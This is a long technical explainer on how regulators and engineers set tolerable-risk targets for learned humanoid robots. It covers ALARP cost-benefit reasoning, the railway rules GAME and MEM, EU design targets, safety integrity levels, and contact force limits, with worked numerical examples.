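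Without the detectors, the robots injure one person a year on average and kill one every 1,000 years. The detectors prevent three quarters of this harm. The monetary values per case come from HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026.

| Outcome | Cases a year without detectors | Cases prevented a year | Value per case | Value a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.001 | 0.00075 | £2,264,000 | £1,698 |
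| Injury with 7 or more days off work | 0.3 | 0.225 | £45,600 | £10,260 |
| Injury with up to 6 days off work | 0.7 | 0.525 | £1,300 | £683 |
| Total | | | | £12,641 |

The value of preventing a death is a price for small reductions in risk, not for a particular person's life. At £2,264,000 per death, lowering one person's risk of death by 1 in 100,000 is worth about £23. Most of the benefit in this example comes from preventing long absences.

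The detectors cost about four times as much as the harm they prevent. Applying HSE's discount rates of 3.5% a year for future costs and an effective 1.5% for health benefits only lowers the ratio from 4.0 to 3.9. The detectors would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. ALARP may still require them, because a safety measure can be rejected only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the harm it prevents, and what counts as grossly disproportionate depends on how much danger people are already in.

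HSE has no formula for deciding when a cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Its inspectors of major hazards, such as chemical plants, use the rules of thumb in *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*. When a risk is close to broadly acceptable, they expect an employer to spend at least as much as the benefit is worth, and possibly twice as much. At the upper limit, they expect at least ten times as much. The worker at the conveyor has a 1 in 2,000 yearly chance of being killed by a robot, which is half the upper limit. A cost of four times the benefit is therefore probably not grossly disproportionate, and the warehouse should fit the detectors.

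If all 40 workers shared the exposure equally, each would have a yearly risk of 1 in 40,000, and the decision would be harder. HSE's nuclear inspectors started from a factor of up to three for workers, which would let the warehouse refuse.

The warehouse can't install a cheaper safeguard instead of the detectors, such as a painted walkway that prevents a quarter of the injuries, because it must adopt every option, or combination of options, that is reasonably practicable. It must also subtract any new danger a safeguard creates from that safeguard's benefit. If the detectors made some robots stop abruptly and fall on people, causing one long absence every ten years, the yearly benefit would drop to about £8,100 and the ratio would rise to 6.2.

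### Why beating a human benchmark is not enough

A robot can be safer than the worker it replaces and still break the ALARP rule. Suppose the robots in this warehouse were ten times safer, with one injury per two million robot-hours, which is less than half the like-for-like benchmark for harm to colleagues. The detectors would then cost 40 times the value of the harm they prevented, and the warehouse could almost certainly decline to install them. But suppose slowing down at blind corners would prevent half of the remaining injuries and cost £1,000 a year in lost output. The benefit would be worth about £840 a year, so the cost would not be grossly disproportionate and the robots would have to slow down.

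For the same reason, a manufacturer whose cars rolled through stop signs could not defend the fault by pointing to the lives its cars saved elsewhere.

However, ALARP does not guarantee that a robot is safer than a person. A robot that injured co-workers three times as often as a human worker does could comply if each person's risk stayed below the upper limit and every further precaution was grossly disproportionate to its safety benefit. A regulator who also wants robots to be safer than people needs to require that separately.

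The duty is more demanding for software, because one update can correct a whole fleet, often at a low cost per robot. But the manufacturer must count the cost of testing the new policy, and retraining may introduce new mistakes. ALARP does not require every available improvement, although employers should periodically review whether new ones have become reasonably practicable.

### Removing a safeguard to save money

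After three years without an injury, the warehouse manager might want to remove the detectors. They are already paid for, but removing them would save £25,000 a year in maintenance and delivery delays, while causing extra harm valued at about £12,600. The argument that an employer may drop a safeguard because it costs more than it saves is known as reverse ALARP.

Inspectors from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) may not accept a less protective option just because it is much cheaper, and HSE does not allow cost-benefit analysis to undermine existing good practice. Employers must keep reducing risk until further steps would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, but this duty does not entitle them to increase risk when that would be profitable. If it did, a warehouse could keep the savings from a cheaper option while its workers bore the extra risk.

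The clean record is also weak evidence. In the example, the expected number of injuries over three years with the detectors fitted is 0.75, so the warehouse would have a 47% chance of seeing none. We can learn almost nothing from those years about how often the robots would hurt people without the detectors.

An economist might object that the money could prevent more injuries if spent elsewhere, for example on better lifting equipment. This is a fair criticism of a rule that treats adding and removing safeguards differently, but it would be stronger if the warehouse had to spend the savings on safety.

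HSE accepts relaxing a control when sound evidence shows that the hazard is much less dangerous than people thought, provided the risk remains ALARP. An employer may also drop a voluntary measure that goes beyond the recognised standard. Without that exception, companies might hesitate to try a new safeguard in case they could never remove it.

### When the risk of a new policy is unknown

The price of the detectors is easy to find out. The injury rate without them is not, especially just after the manufacturer has retrained the policy, and the decision depends heavily on it:

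| Injury rate without detectors | Value of harm prevented a year | Cost divided by benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times lower than assumed | £1,264 | 40 |
| As assumed, one per 200,000 robot-hours | £12,641 | 4.0 |
| Ten times higher than assumed | £126,410 | 0.4 |

An error of this size would not be unusual. According to HSE, estimates of how often a major accident will happen can be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

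To prove that the detectors were grossly disproportionate at a ratio of ten, the warehouse would need to show that its robots injured fewer than two people per million hours without detectors. This would take about 1.5 million injury-free hours, or more than seven years for the fleet, with people nearby and no change of policy. The employer has to prove gross disproportion, so in practice a lack of data favours fitting the detectors.

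Under HSE's approach to uncertainty, the less an assessor knows about how likely an accident is, the more weight they give to its consequences. In the extreme case, they assume the accident will happen. For a 284-pound humanoid, this means assuming that the policy will at some point steer the robot into a person, and then making sure that the collision is survivable.

Good practice therefore matters more for learned robots than for machines with a long record. HSE expects employers to follow it regardless of the estimated risk or how briefly people are exposed. For example, a machine that needs a guard still needs one if it runs for only five minutes a day. Inspectors can check that a robot has an independent speed limiter without knowing how often its policy makes mistakes.

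Nobody has yet settled what good practice is for these robots. The main standard for humanoids in workplaces is still in draft, and fencing off a robot defeats the purpose if it is meant to share an aisle with people. For new technology with no relevant good practice, HSE tells employers to follow existing practice as far as they can and then compare risk and cost from first principles. But employers can't make that comparison without a risk estimate, and a new policy doesn't have one.

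Engineers know a good deal from other machinery about speed limits, emergency stops and guards for moving parts. Most of this applies to a robot's body whatever software controls it, although a legged robot needs a way to stop without falling. This knowledge helps much less with errors of judgement, such as leaving a bin where someone will trip over it.

HSE decides what counts as good practice in discussion with employers, unions, trade associations and suppliers. In a young industry, the suppliers may be the only ones with much data. A precaution does not become good practice just because a few companies adopt it, so Agility's decision to give its newest robot an independent safety controller doesn't oblige companies that buy from its competitors to demand one. But if an inspector asked why their robots lacked one, those companies would have to show that the cost was grossly disproportionate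 to the reduction in risk, and few of them would have the injury data to do so.

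## Railway rules for accepting new systems

Railways often have to decide whether a new signalling system or driverless metro is safe enough before it has any accident record. Apart from ALARP, European engineers mainly use two rules. The French rule, GAME, compares the new system with an existing one. The German rule, MEM, limits how much one technical system may add to a person's yearly risk of death. Both appear in CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2017), part of the European railway safety standard EN 50126, but only as guidance in an annex. The standard sets no safety targets.

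### What "overall" means in GAME

GAME stands for *globalement au moins équivalent*, "overall at least equivalent". Some writers call it GAMAB, "overall at least as good". A decree of May 2003 made the rule compulsory for French urban guided transport, such as metros and trams, according to STRMTG, the state agency that checks the safety of these systems. A 2017 decree applies it to the safety of passengers, operating staff and third parties.

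The word "overall" lets a new system be worse in one respect if it is better in another. Suppose a fenced robot cell replaces a station where workers lift cartons onto pallets. The table gives invented figures for the harm each would cause per million hours. It converts all harm into lighter injuries using a rule from EN 50126. *A possible universal approach for risk assessments* (Bianco, Mariani and Schlatter, 2016) describes this rule, which counts one death as ten serious injuries or 100 lighter ones.

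| Hazard | Manual station | Robot cell |
|---|---|---|
| Strains from lifting | 30 | 3 |
| Dropped cartons | 8 | 4 |
| People trapped or struck by machinery | 2 | 15 |
| Total | 40 | 22 |

The cell does 7.5 times as much harm by trapping and striking people, but total harm falls by 45%. On a simple reading of GAME, the warehouse may install the cell.

French regulators read the rule more narrowly. STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022) does not credit a new tram line for passengers who switch from road vehicles, because such credits would lower the safety of future tram systems. By analogy, the robot cell should get no credit for preventing lifting strains. With those strains left out of the comparison, the cell causes 19 units of harm against the manual station's 10, and fails. The analogy is imperfect, since car crashes happen outside the tram system while the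 strains happen at the station the robot replaces. But both cases raise much the same question of whether a new system should get credit for the injuries it prevents.

The manufacturer could still pass by reducing the trapping hazard. STRMTG allows a better design elsewhere, or an operating rule, to make up for a weakness in one part of a system. If the manufacturer added a gate that stops the robot when someone opens it, and this cut the trapping figure from 15 to 5, the cell would cause 9 units of harm and pass without any credit for strains.

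A railway can't use a fall in accidents that hurt one person at a time to justify a higher risk of fires, collisions or derailments. By the same rule, fewer crushed hands would not justify a robot whose batteries made a major warehouse fire more likely. STRMTG thinks a purely numerical argument is unsuitable for a whole transport system because too many factors interact. A French inspector would therefore want much more than the table above.

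### Finding a system to compare with

The existing system must have run for at least two years without an accident or near miss that revealed a safety defect. It must also do a comparable job under comparable conditions, so engineers compare metros with metros and trams with trams. They must also identify where good practice has improved since the existing system was built, and either meet the newer standard or justify each difference. The target therefore tends to get stricter with each generation.

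Few robots could meet these conditions. A manual station may not be an acceptable comparison for a robot cell, although the decree allows comparison with systems that perform a similar function. Agility's Digit 5 will reach its first customers in mid-2027, so it could not have a two-year record before mid-2029. If its maker retrained the policy during those two years, part of the record would be for a system that had since changed. A general-purpose robot that carries bins and unloads lorries may need a separate comparison for each job.

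Two years without an injury are also weak evidence of safety. The 50-robot warehouse fleet described at the start would accumulate 400,000 hours in that time. The upper bound on its injury rate would still be 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, about seven times the like-for-like benchmark for warehouse workers.

France has already faced this problem with driverless road vehicles, to which it also applies GAME. STRMTG's *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025) sets out what to do when a vehicle has no suitable predecessor. Engineers list every hazard and look for a recognised standard from another field that covers it, such as a railway standard for fire protection. If none fits, they use accident records from other kinds of transport to set a target rate, per kilometre or per hour, for each level of severity. They add a safety margin because the technology is new and the public is sensitive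 about it, but the guide gives no figure for the margin. Each route also needs its own analysis because traffic and road layout differ.

This procedure could be adapted to robots fairly easily, with a warehouse in place of a route. However, the guide excludes the loading and unloading of goods, which is much of what a warehouse humanoid does. It covers loading workers only outside that work, for example if the vehicle drives off afterwards and hits one of them.

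The safety record of new airliners is an argument against applying GAME too strictly at launch. *Macroscopic Safety Requirements for Highly Automated Driving* (Junietz, Steininger and Winner, 2019) cites Airbus data showing that each new generation of airliner at first had a higher rate of fatal accidents than the aircraft already flying, but had the lowest rate after five to ten years. A regulator who required equal safety from the first flight would have kept these aircraft on the ground. The overall accident rate did not visibly rise in the early years because few of the new aircraft were flying. The data therefore support introducing robots in small numbers more than they support accepting a dangerous robot.

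### How MEM reaches 10⁻⁵ deaths a year

MEM stands for minimum endogenous mortality, and it needs no predecessor. Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk Assessment*, start from the yearly rate of deaths caused by technology in a broad sense, including work, machines, transport, do-it-yourself and sport. In developed countries this rate is lowest between the ages of 5 and 15, where the rule puts it at 2 × 10⁻⁴ per person. A new system must not raise it significantly, and engineers have set the largest acceptable increase at one twentieth:

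2 × 10⁻⁴ / 20 = 10⁻⁵ deaths per person per year

The division by 20 allows for the fact that people are exposed to several technical systems at once.

Researchers disagree about what the starting figure includes. Junietz and colleagues take it to be deaths from all causes at about the age of ten. They also note that EN 50126 uses death rates from the 1980s, and that recent German rates would reduce the limit to about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. If only deaths caused by technology should count, an up-to-date limit would be lower still, because these are only some of the deaths at that age. If deaths from all causes count, a better treatment for childhood leukaemia would, oddly, tighten the safety limit for robots.

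Even the older MEM limit of 10⁻⁵ is ten times stricter than the highest risk that Britain's HSE considers tolerable for the public. But a robot at that limit would still nearly quadruple the average British worker's risk of being killed at work, which is 1 in 270,000 a year.

The hourly target is the yearly limit divided by the hours a person spends near the robot. The last column applies the rule of three to the older limit.

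| Time spent near the robot | Hours a year | Deaths per hour, older limit | Deaths per hour, updated limit | Death-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time work | 2,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 600 million |
| At home, 16 waking hours a day | 5,840 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.8 billion |
| At home, day and night | 8,760 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.6 billion |

A robot that someone lives with all day therefore needs to be more than four times as safe per hour as one that someone works with. A disabled person who rarely leaves home and depends on the robot for care could well be in this position.

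These targets assume one robot per person. In the 50-robot warehouse, the worker at the conveyor has half the exposure, so keeping that worker's risk within 10⁻⁵ would require the robots to cause no more than 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per robot-hour.

### Limits for injuries and for large accidents

The EN 50126 conversion gives looser limits for injuries, at 10⁻⁴ serious injuries and 10⁻³ lighter ones per person per year. At 2,000 hours a year, these are 5 × 10⁻⁸ and 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The limit for lighter injuries is about half the like-for-like warehouse benchmark of 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, so the two methods roughly agree even though one starts from child mortality and the other from warehouse injury logs. Fifty robots working 20 hours a day would need 16 years without an injury to show that they met the limit for lighter injuries.

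Bianco and colleagues, of the Swiss Federal Railways, use 10⁻⁵ deaths a year as the limit for passengers but allow 10⁻⁴ for train drivers, because drivers can do more to prevent an accident. They apply these limits to the most exposed people, such as daily commuters. By this reasoning, a warehouse worker who shares an aisle with a robot should probably get the passenger limit, despite being an employee like the driver, because the worker doesn't control the robot.

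If a risk is within these limits, the Swiss engineers apply ALARP. At this stage they give extra weight to accidents that kill many people, multiplying the harm by

0.8 × √severity

For accidents that cause only deaths, the severity is the number killed. One accident that kills ten people then counts as much as about 32 accidents that each kill one. This weighting would justify spending more to prevent a fault that could make many robots fail together. Bianco and colleagues acknowledge that it is controversial, but think engineers need to agree on how to handle it.

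### The EU's three routes to acceptance

EU law doesn't require railways to use GAME or MEM, but a railway making a significant change must show that each hazard is acceptable by at least one of three routes. *Is it safe enough?* (van Veen, 2014) illustrates them. The railway can follow a code of practice. If a new train brakes as hard as the regulations require, nobody has to calculate the risk of weaker brakes. The railway can also compare the system with a similar one, as GAME does. Builders have made station platforms in more or less the same way for 170 years, so a new one of the usual design raises few questions. Otherwise, the railway must estimate the risk explicitly and judge whether it is acceptable.

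A robot maker could use all three, because the method assesses each hazard separately. Existing codes already cover much of what can go wrong with batteries and emergency stops. The arm might be similar enough to one with a good record to be accepted by comparison. The policy would usually need an explicit estimate, which is the method's weakest part. Van Veen warns that for something entirely new, most of the data are educated guesses and analysts can only find the risks they can imagine. Companies also often set their own limits for acceptable risk, so two of them can reach different verdicts on the same risk.

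The EU sets limits, called design targets, on the failure rates of technical systems. In 2014 the only target was for failures that could lead directly to a catastrophe, which could occur no more than 10⁻⁹ times per operating hour. A 2015 amendment kept this limit for failures where the resulting accident would typically affect many people and kill several, and added a limit of 10⁻⁷ per operating hour where it would affect very few people but kill at least one. A railway that meets the relevant target does not have to reduce the risk further, provided it has also controlled design faults. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Guide for the application of the CSM design targets (CSM-DT)* (2017) explains how to use the targets.

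A humanoid that collapsed on someone would normally fall under the limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour. If it worked beside one person for 2,000 hours a year and collapsed on them as often as that limit allows, the chance of a collapse would be 2 × 10⁻⁴ a year. To stay within MEM's 10⁻⁵ a year, no more than one in 20 of these collapses could be fatal. Italian railway rules from 2007 classed a single death as catastrophic, and under that definition the robot's failure limit would be 100 times stricter.

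A design target such as 10⁻⁷ could apply to a robot's motor controller, but not to how often its learned policy may be wrong. A railway has to show that it meets the targets for random failures of electronic parts. EU law handles systematic failures, which recur whenever the same conditions do, through quality controls during development. Most of a learned robot's mistakes are probably systematic, such as misjudging a step under skylight glare.

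### Choosing between GAME and MEM for robots

GAME is the better rule when a robot takes over a well-documented job from a similar machine, because its target is based on real accidents. Like positive risk balance, it barely accounts for who gets hurt. Haugen and Rausand point out that two systems that are equally safe overall can distribute the risk quite differently. MEM limits the risk to each person separately and works for a robot with no predecessor, so it currently suits humanoids better.

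Junietz and colleagues combine the rules. For people who choose to ride in an automated car on the motorway, they add MEM's allowance to the existing risk of driving there. The total is 8.6 × 10⁻⁶ deaths a year, about 40% more than the current risk, which they think riders would accept in return for the benefits. For other road users, who get little from the technology, they allow only 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, about 34 times less. Most people who work near a robot are closer to the second group, since the savings go mainly to the company that bought it.

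MEM's biggest weakness is the share it gives each system. The figure of one twentieth is a convention, and the rule doesn't stop a person from being exposed to 40 systems that each use their full share. What counts as one system is also unclear. If each of the warehouse's 50 robots had its own share, together they could add 5 × 10⁻⁴ to a worker's yearly risk of death, two and a half times the figure the rule starts from.

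Junietz and colleagues avoid this for other road users by giving all automated cars one shared allowance, so the limit for each car tightens as more of them join the traffic. Under the same approach, a warehouse that doubled its fleet would need robots twice as safe. A manufacturer can't know how many robots a customer will buy, so the limit for a site would have to apply to the warehouse operator as well.

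## From tolerable harm to safety integrity levels

To choose a brake or a sensor that meets a limit on deaths per person per year, an engineer first has to convert the limit into a failure rate for a particular piece of equipment. In machinery, that equipment is usually a safety function, a combination of sensor, logic and actuator that detects one kind of dangerous situation and brings the machine to a safe state. For example, a light curtain stops a robot when somebody walks through the beam.

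A safety integrity level (SIL) is a measure of how reliable a safety function must be. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a textbook chapter from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, notes that a SIL always belongs to a specific function, not to the whole system. Calling a robot "SIL 3" therefore means little until the manufacturer names the function.

### SIL and performance level bands

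The general standard for functional safety, IEC 61508, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a safety function that is needed more than once a year, each SIL corresponds to a band of PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the function unable to act. Robot makers more often use ISO 13849, which has five performance levels (PLs), from a to e. Certifico lists the PFH band for each PL.

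| Dangerous failures per hour | SIL | Performance level | One failure per, at worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | None | a | 10,000 hours |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 | b | 100,000 hours |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | c | 330,000 hours |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 | d | 1 million hours |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 | e | 10 million hours |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 4 | None | 100 million hours |

The failure rates of a function's parts add up. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) cite an emergency stop designed by their employer, Siemens. The button and its monitoring contribute 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, the safety controller 5.0 × 10⁻⁹, and the two switches that cut the power 1.45 × 10⁻⁹. The total of about 7.4 × 10⁻⁹ easily meets SIL 3. In *The dual aspects of robot safety*, Brandt (2023) warns that the limit applies to the whole function, so if a warehouse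 connects its own scanner to a robot, the scanner's failure rate counts toward the limit.

### What the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 requires

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares its 2011 and 2025 editions. The 2011 edition required PL d for every robot. The 2025 edition requires only PL b or SIL 1 for Class I robots, whose moving arm weighs no more than 10 kg, pushes with no more than 50 newtons and moves no faster than 250 mm per second. All other robots are in Class II and need PL d or SIL 2. Agility's Digit 5 can lift 50 pounds, which takes about 220 newtons, so its arms would be in Class II.

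The second part of the standard sets default levels for individual functions. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the default is PL d for a protective stop, such as one triggered by a light curtain, and PL c for an emergency stop button. A designer can choose a different level after a more thorough risk assessment. The EU recognised both parts in September 2026, so a manufacturer that follows them can presume that it meets the safety requirements they cover.

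The standard's scope is a bigger problem for humanoids than its levels. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the first part of the standard, excludes healthcare robots, household products and robots in places open to the public. It also excludes hazards from a robot moving around on a mobile platform, so at best it covers a humanoid's arms.

### Deriving the allowed failure rate

In the dropped-bin example, one in 20 hazardous failures injured someone. For a failed safety function, that share is the product of three chances: that somebody is within the robot's reach, that they fail to get out of the way, and that the injury is as severe as the target specifies. The allowed failure rate is therefore

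allowed hazardous failure rate = tolerable harm rate / (chance a person is in reach × chance they cannot avoid it × chance the injury is that severe)

Take a tolerable rate of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per hour, which the British regulator considers broadly acceptable. If somebody is in reach 10% of the time, cannot escape in half of those cases, and dies in one in ten of the collisions that result, then

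5 × 10⁻¹⁰ / (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ / 0.005 = 10⁻⁷ per hour

This is the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3. One failure in 200 kills someone, so the tolerable failure rate for the function is 200 times the tolerable death rate for the robot. The calculation treats every dangerous failure of the function as a hazardous failure of the robot. This is reasonable where people cross the robot's path many times a day, because someone will need the function soon after it fails.

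The answer depends heavily on the three chances:

| Situation | In reach | Cannot avoid | Fatal | Allowed failures per hour | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2/3 boundary |
| Much lighter robot | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1/2 boundary |
| Robot approaches from behind | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | SIL 3 |
| Busy aisle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | SIL 3 |
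| Busy aisle, no escape, heavy robot | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | SIL 4 |

The strictest limit is 500 times lower than the loosest, although both assume the same tolerable death rate. These chances are mostly guesses for humanoids, because few have worked among people. The chances may also depend on one another. A crowded aisle puts more people within reach and leaves them less room to step aside, so an engineer who estimates each chance separately may set too loose a limit.

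The choice of tolerable death rate matters even more. At the highest risk that the British regulator tolerates for workers, the original example would allow 10⁻⁴ failures per hour, which is too high for any SIL. The number of robots also matters. In the 50-robot warehouse, keeping the conveyor worker's risk within the broadly acceptable level would require at most 2 × 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, or SIL 4.

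The formula can also convert a failure rate into a death rate. Under the original assumptions, a function that only just met PL d, with 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, would allow 5 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour. That is 2.7 times the average British death rate at work and happens to equal the older MEM limit for a full-time worker.

Many engineers skip this arithmetic and use a chart in ISO 13849 based on whether the injury could be irreversible, whether people are exposed often, and whether they can avoid the harm. When the injury could be irreversible and exposure is frequent, the chart gives PL d if people can avoid the harm under some conditions and PL e if they hardly ever can. The chart is quick to use, but it doesn't show a tolerable death rate, so its users can't see what level of harm they have accepted.

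### Mistakes in setting the target

Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018), in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, describe errors they found as safety consultants to chemical plants and similar sites. Companies with similar hazards sometimes used targets that were orders of magnitude apart, and each order of magnitude changes the required SIL by one level. Because of wrong targets and other mistakes, some assessments required SIL 3 for events that would do little harm. In a few cases the errors cancelled out. The consultants don't report how often any of this happened, and they sell advice on doing it properly, but they note that the British regulator has also found companies' justifications generally poor.

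One common error is to mix individual and group risk. Suppose somebody is within reach of a robot in an aisle 10% of the time, but 40 workers share that exposure equally, so each is in reach only 0.25% of the time. To keep each worker's risk at the broadly acceptable level, the safety function may fail 4 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour, which is SIL 1. An engineer who combined the individual limit with the 10% figure would get 10⁻⁷ per hour and specify a function 40 times more reliable than the individual limit requires. The stricter figure might still be right for the group, but the engineer would need to justify it with a limit on group risk.

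Some companies also tighten the individual limit when more people are present. They reason that if one person may face a risk of 10⁻⁵ a year, ten people may face only 10⁻⁶ each. This is wrong because a person's own risk doesn't depend on who else is in danger. The number of people belongs in a separate limit on societal risk.

An individual limit also has to cover every hazard a person faces, so Stanley and colleagues recommend dividing it by ten before applying it to a single type of accident. The original example above assigned the whole limit to one safety function, but a humanoid can also kill by falling, dropping a load or catching fire. Dividing by ten would lower the allowed rate to 10⁻⁸, the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4. Errors of a factor of ten are easy to make, and the paper's text contains one in a recommended target, although the table beside it has the correct figure.

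### Why a learned policy has no PFH

Engineers calculate PFH from data on how parts wear out. For a power switch, they start with the number of cycles it survives in tests. They estimate what share of its failures are dangerous, how many of those the system would detect, and how often one cause would disable both switches in a pair. The calculation works because such failures are roughly random. Two switches rarely jam in the same hour, so adding a second makes the function much more reliable.

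A policy's mistakes are mostly systematic, so a second copy helps much less. If a robot fails to recognise a person crouching behind a pallet, a second copy of the policy given the same camera image will fail too. The error rate also depends on the site. Suppose the policy misses one crouching person in 100. In a warehouse where this situation arises once per 1,000 hours, the error rate is 10⁻⁵ per hour. Where it arises every hour, the same software has an error rate of 10⁻² per hour.

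Ordinary software has systematic faults too, and PFH does not capture all of them. The standards deal with them by controlling how engineers write and check the code, with stricter rules at higher SILs. A learned policy does not fit this approach because, as Lundteigen explains, its specification is only implicit in its training data, and nobody can review its code as they would a conventional program's. The current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, does not permit AI. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report, describes methods for using AI inside safety functions. Committees are turning the report into a more formal specification, and one part of it, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, was still a committee draft in April 2026.

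A manufacturer could try to measure the policy's error rate instead. By the rule of three, supporting a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour takes 30 million hours of operation without a hazardous failure. Fifty robots working 20 hours a day would need 82 years to reach that total, and retraining the policy could mean starting again.

### A rated safety function around an unrated policy

The usual solution is to add a simpler, separate controller, with no learned software, to guard against the policy's mistakes. It might slow the robot near people or stop it at a boundary. The SIL applies only to this safety function, so the policy doesn't need one.

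In principle, a good policy could justify a less reliable safety function. IEC 61508 has a second measure for functions that people need less than once a year, the probability of failure on demand (PFD):

hazard rate = demand rate × PFD

Suppose the policy endangers someone once per 10,000 hours, which is once every five years if the robot works 2,000 hours a year. To keep the hazard rate at 10⁻⁷ per hour, the safety function can fail on at most one demand in 1,000. If the policy were ten times safer, the function could fail on at most one demand in 100, which is one SIL lower. But showing that the policy is that safe would take 300,000 hours without an error, so buying the better safety function is usually easier. In a shared aisle this trade-off may not apply, because people walking past will trigger the function far more than once a year.

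Ding and colleagues built such a system around a small humanoid, the Unitree G1, which moved one-inch cubes in a partly enclosed space of 3 by 1.5 metres. A light curtain guarded the open side, and a certified controller sent stop commands to the robot by radio. Established methods could be used to assess all the equipment up to that point, but not the robot itself. The ordinary Siemens design stops a machine by cutting its power, but a walking humanoid would fall over, so the robot's own balancing policy had to bring it to a standstill. The certified equipment therefore relied on the uncertified software it was meant to guard against, and no one has established a PFH for that policy.

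The researchers cut communication with the robot in four different ways, three times each. It stopped without falling every time, within 1.3 seconds. Twelve successful trials are encouraging, but the chance of a fall could still be as high as 22%. The robot can also take up to about 1.1 seconds to come to a standstill after someone breaks the light curtain's beam. At the standard's assumed walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, a person would cover nearly 1.8 metres in that time, more than the depth of the workspace. The light curtain would have to be at least that far from the robot, and further if the robot could walk towards it.

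### Harms a safety function cannot catch

A safety function needs something simple to measure, such as speed, distance or force (limits on force protect people when a robot touches them). Many of the mistakes that a robot with learned behavior could make can't be detected by such measurements.

A stop function can't stop a bin that has already slipped from the gripper from falling. If a robot drops a bin into an aisle once per 1,000 hours, and one in 20 of these bins breaks someone's foot, the robot causes one fracture per 20,000 hours. That is about 45 times the like-for-like benchmark for warehouse workers, and an emergency stop that met SIL 4 would not lower it. Stopping can even cause a drop. Ding and colleagues note that interrupting their robot while it handles an object may leave the object in an uncertain position. The new ISO 10218 does require a normal stop function, which IBF Solutions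 says should not release the load unintentionally.

Giving someone the wrong medicine is an even clearer case. A care robot could hand a patient another person's tablets even though every safety function had worked and it had moved slowly, kept its distance and touched nobody. Designers could add a scanner that checks the label against the patient's prescription, and this simple check could have its own SIL. The scanner would not catch a robot that delivered the right tablets twice, unless somebody had anticipated that mistake too. The only protection against errors nobody has foreseen is a robot whose policy rarely produces them.

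### Whether strict levels keep people in dangerous jobs

*Conservatism in Safety*, a blog post from the chipmaker Analog Devices, discusses whether robots are too safe. If strict requirements make robots expensive, some employers will keep people in dirty and dangerous jobs that robots could do. A somewhat riskier robot might then reduce the total number of injuries. The post also describes how safety margins accumulate. Engineers must assume that networks corrupt one bit in every 100, a figure that, by one explanation, includes a 10,000-fold margin. A widely used source of component failure rates may overstate them about tenfold. If so, a function with a calculated PFH in the SIL 2 band may actually perform at SIL 3.

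Whether a stricter level leads to more deaths depends on how dangerous the old job was. Suppose each robot replaces one full-time worker, and the three chances are the same as in the original example. Robots with stop functions that only just meet PL d would kill 1.0 person per 100,000 robots each year, compared with 0.1 for those that only just meet PL e.

| Deaths a year per 100,000 jobs replaced | US average job | British average job |
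|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the old job | 3.3 | 0.37 |
| Net deaths prevented, PL d | 2.3 | −0.63 |
| Net deaths prevented, PL e | 3.2 | 0.27 |

For the American job, the stricter level would lead to more deaths if its price put off more than about 28% of buyers. For the British job, the cheaper robot kills more people than the job did, so the stricter level is better however many buyers it deters. The calculation favours the robot because it credits the robot in full for the deaths prevented and ignores every death that the stop function could not have prevented.

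The blog post's own evidence is weaker. It cites data showing that robot numbers are rising while robot injuries fall, but gives no figures, and strict standards may have caused the fall. Its examples of excessive margins also concern hardware. A power switch ten times more reliable than its data sheet states does not make up for a learned policy that drops bins, so the argument offers little reason to relax requirements on learned robots.

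The argument is more persuasive for small, weak machines, and the new ISO 10218 has already relaxed the requirements for those. Brandt, whose article first appeared on the blog of the robot maker Universal Robots, adds that too much caution can make a robot less safe. If it stops whenever a loose cable brushes against it, the people who work with it get annoyed and may eventually disable the safety function. This is a reason to avoid making the function too sensitive, but it doesn't count against making it reliable.

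## Force and pressure limits for contact with people

The targets discussed so far limit how often a robot may endanger or injure someone. A contact limit caps how hard the robot may touch a person, regardless of how often it does so. Contact limits are much easier to test, because a tester can drive the robot into a measuring instrument a few dozen times instead of waiting months for a rare failure.

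The best-known limits come from ISO/TS 15066, ISO's 2016 technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) report in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* that ISO moved the limits unchanged into an annex of ISO 10218-2 in 2025. That annex is informative in the British edition, BSI's *BS EN ISO 10218-2:2025* (2025), so its numbers are guidance rather than requirements.

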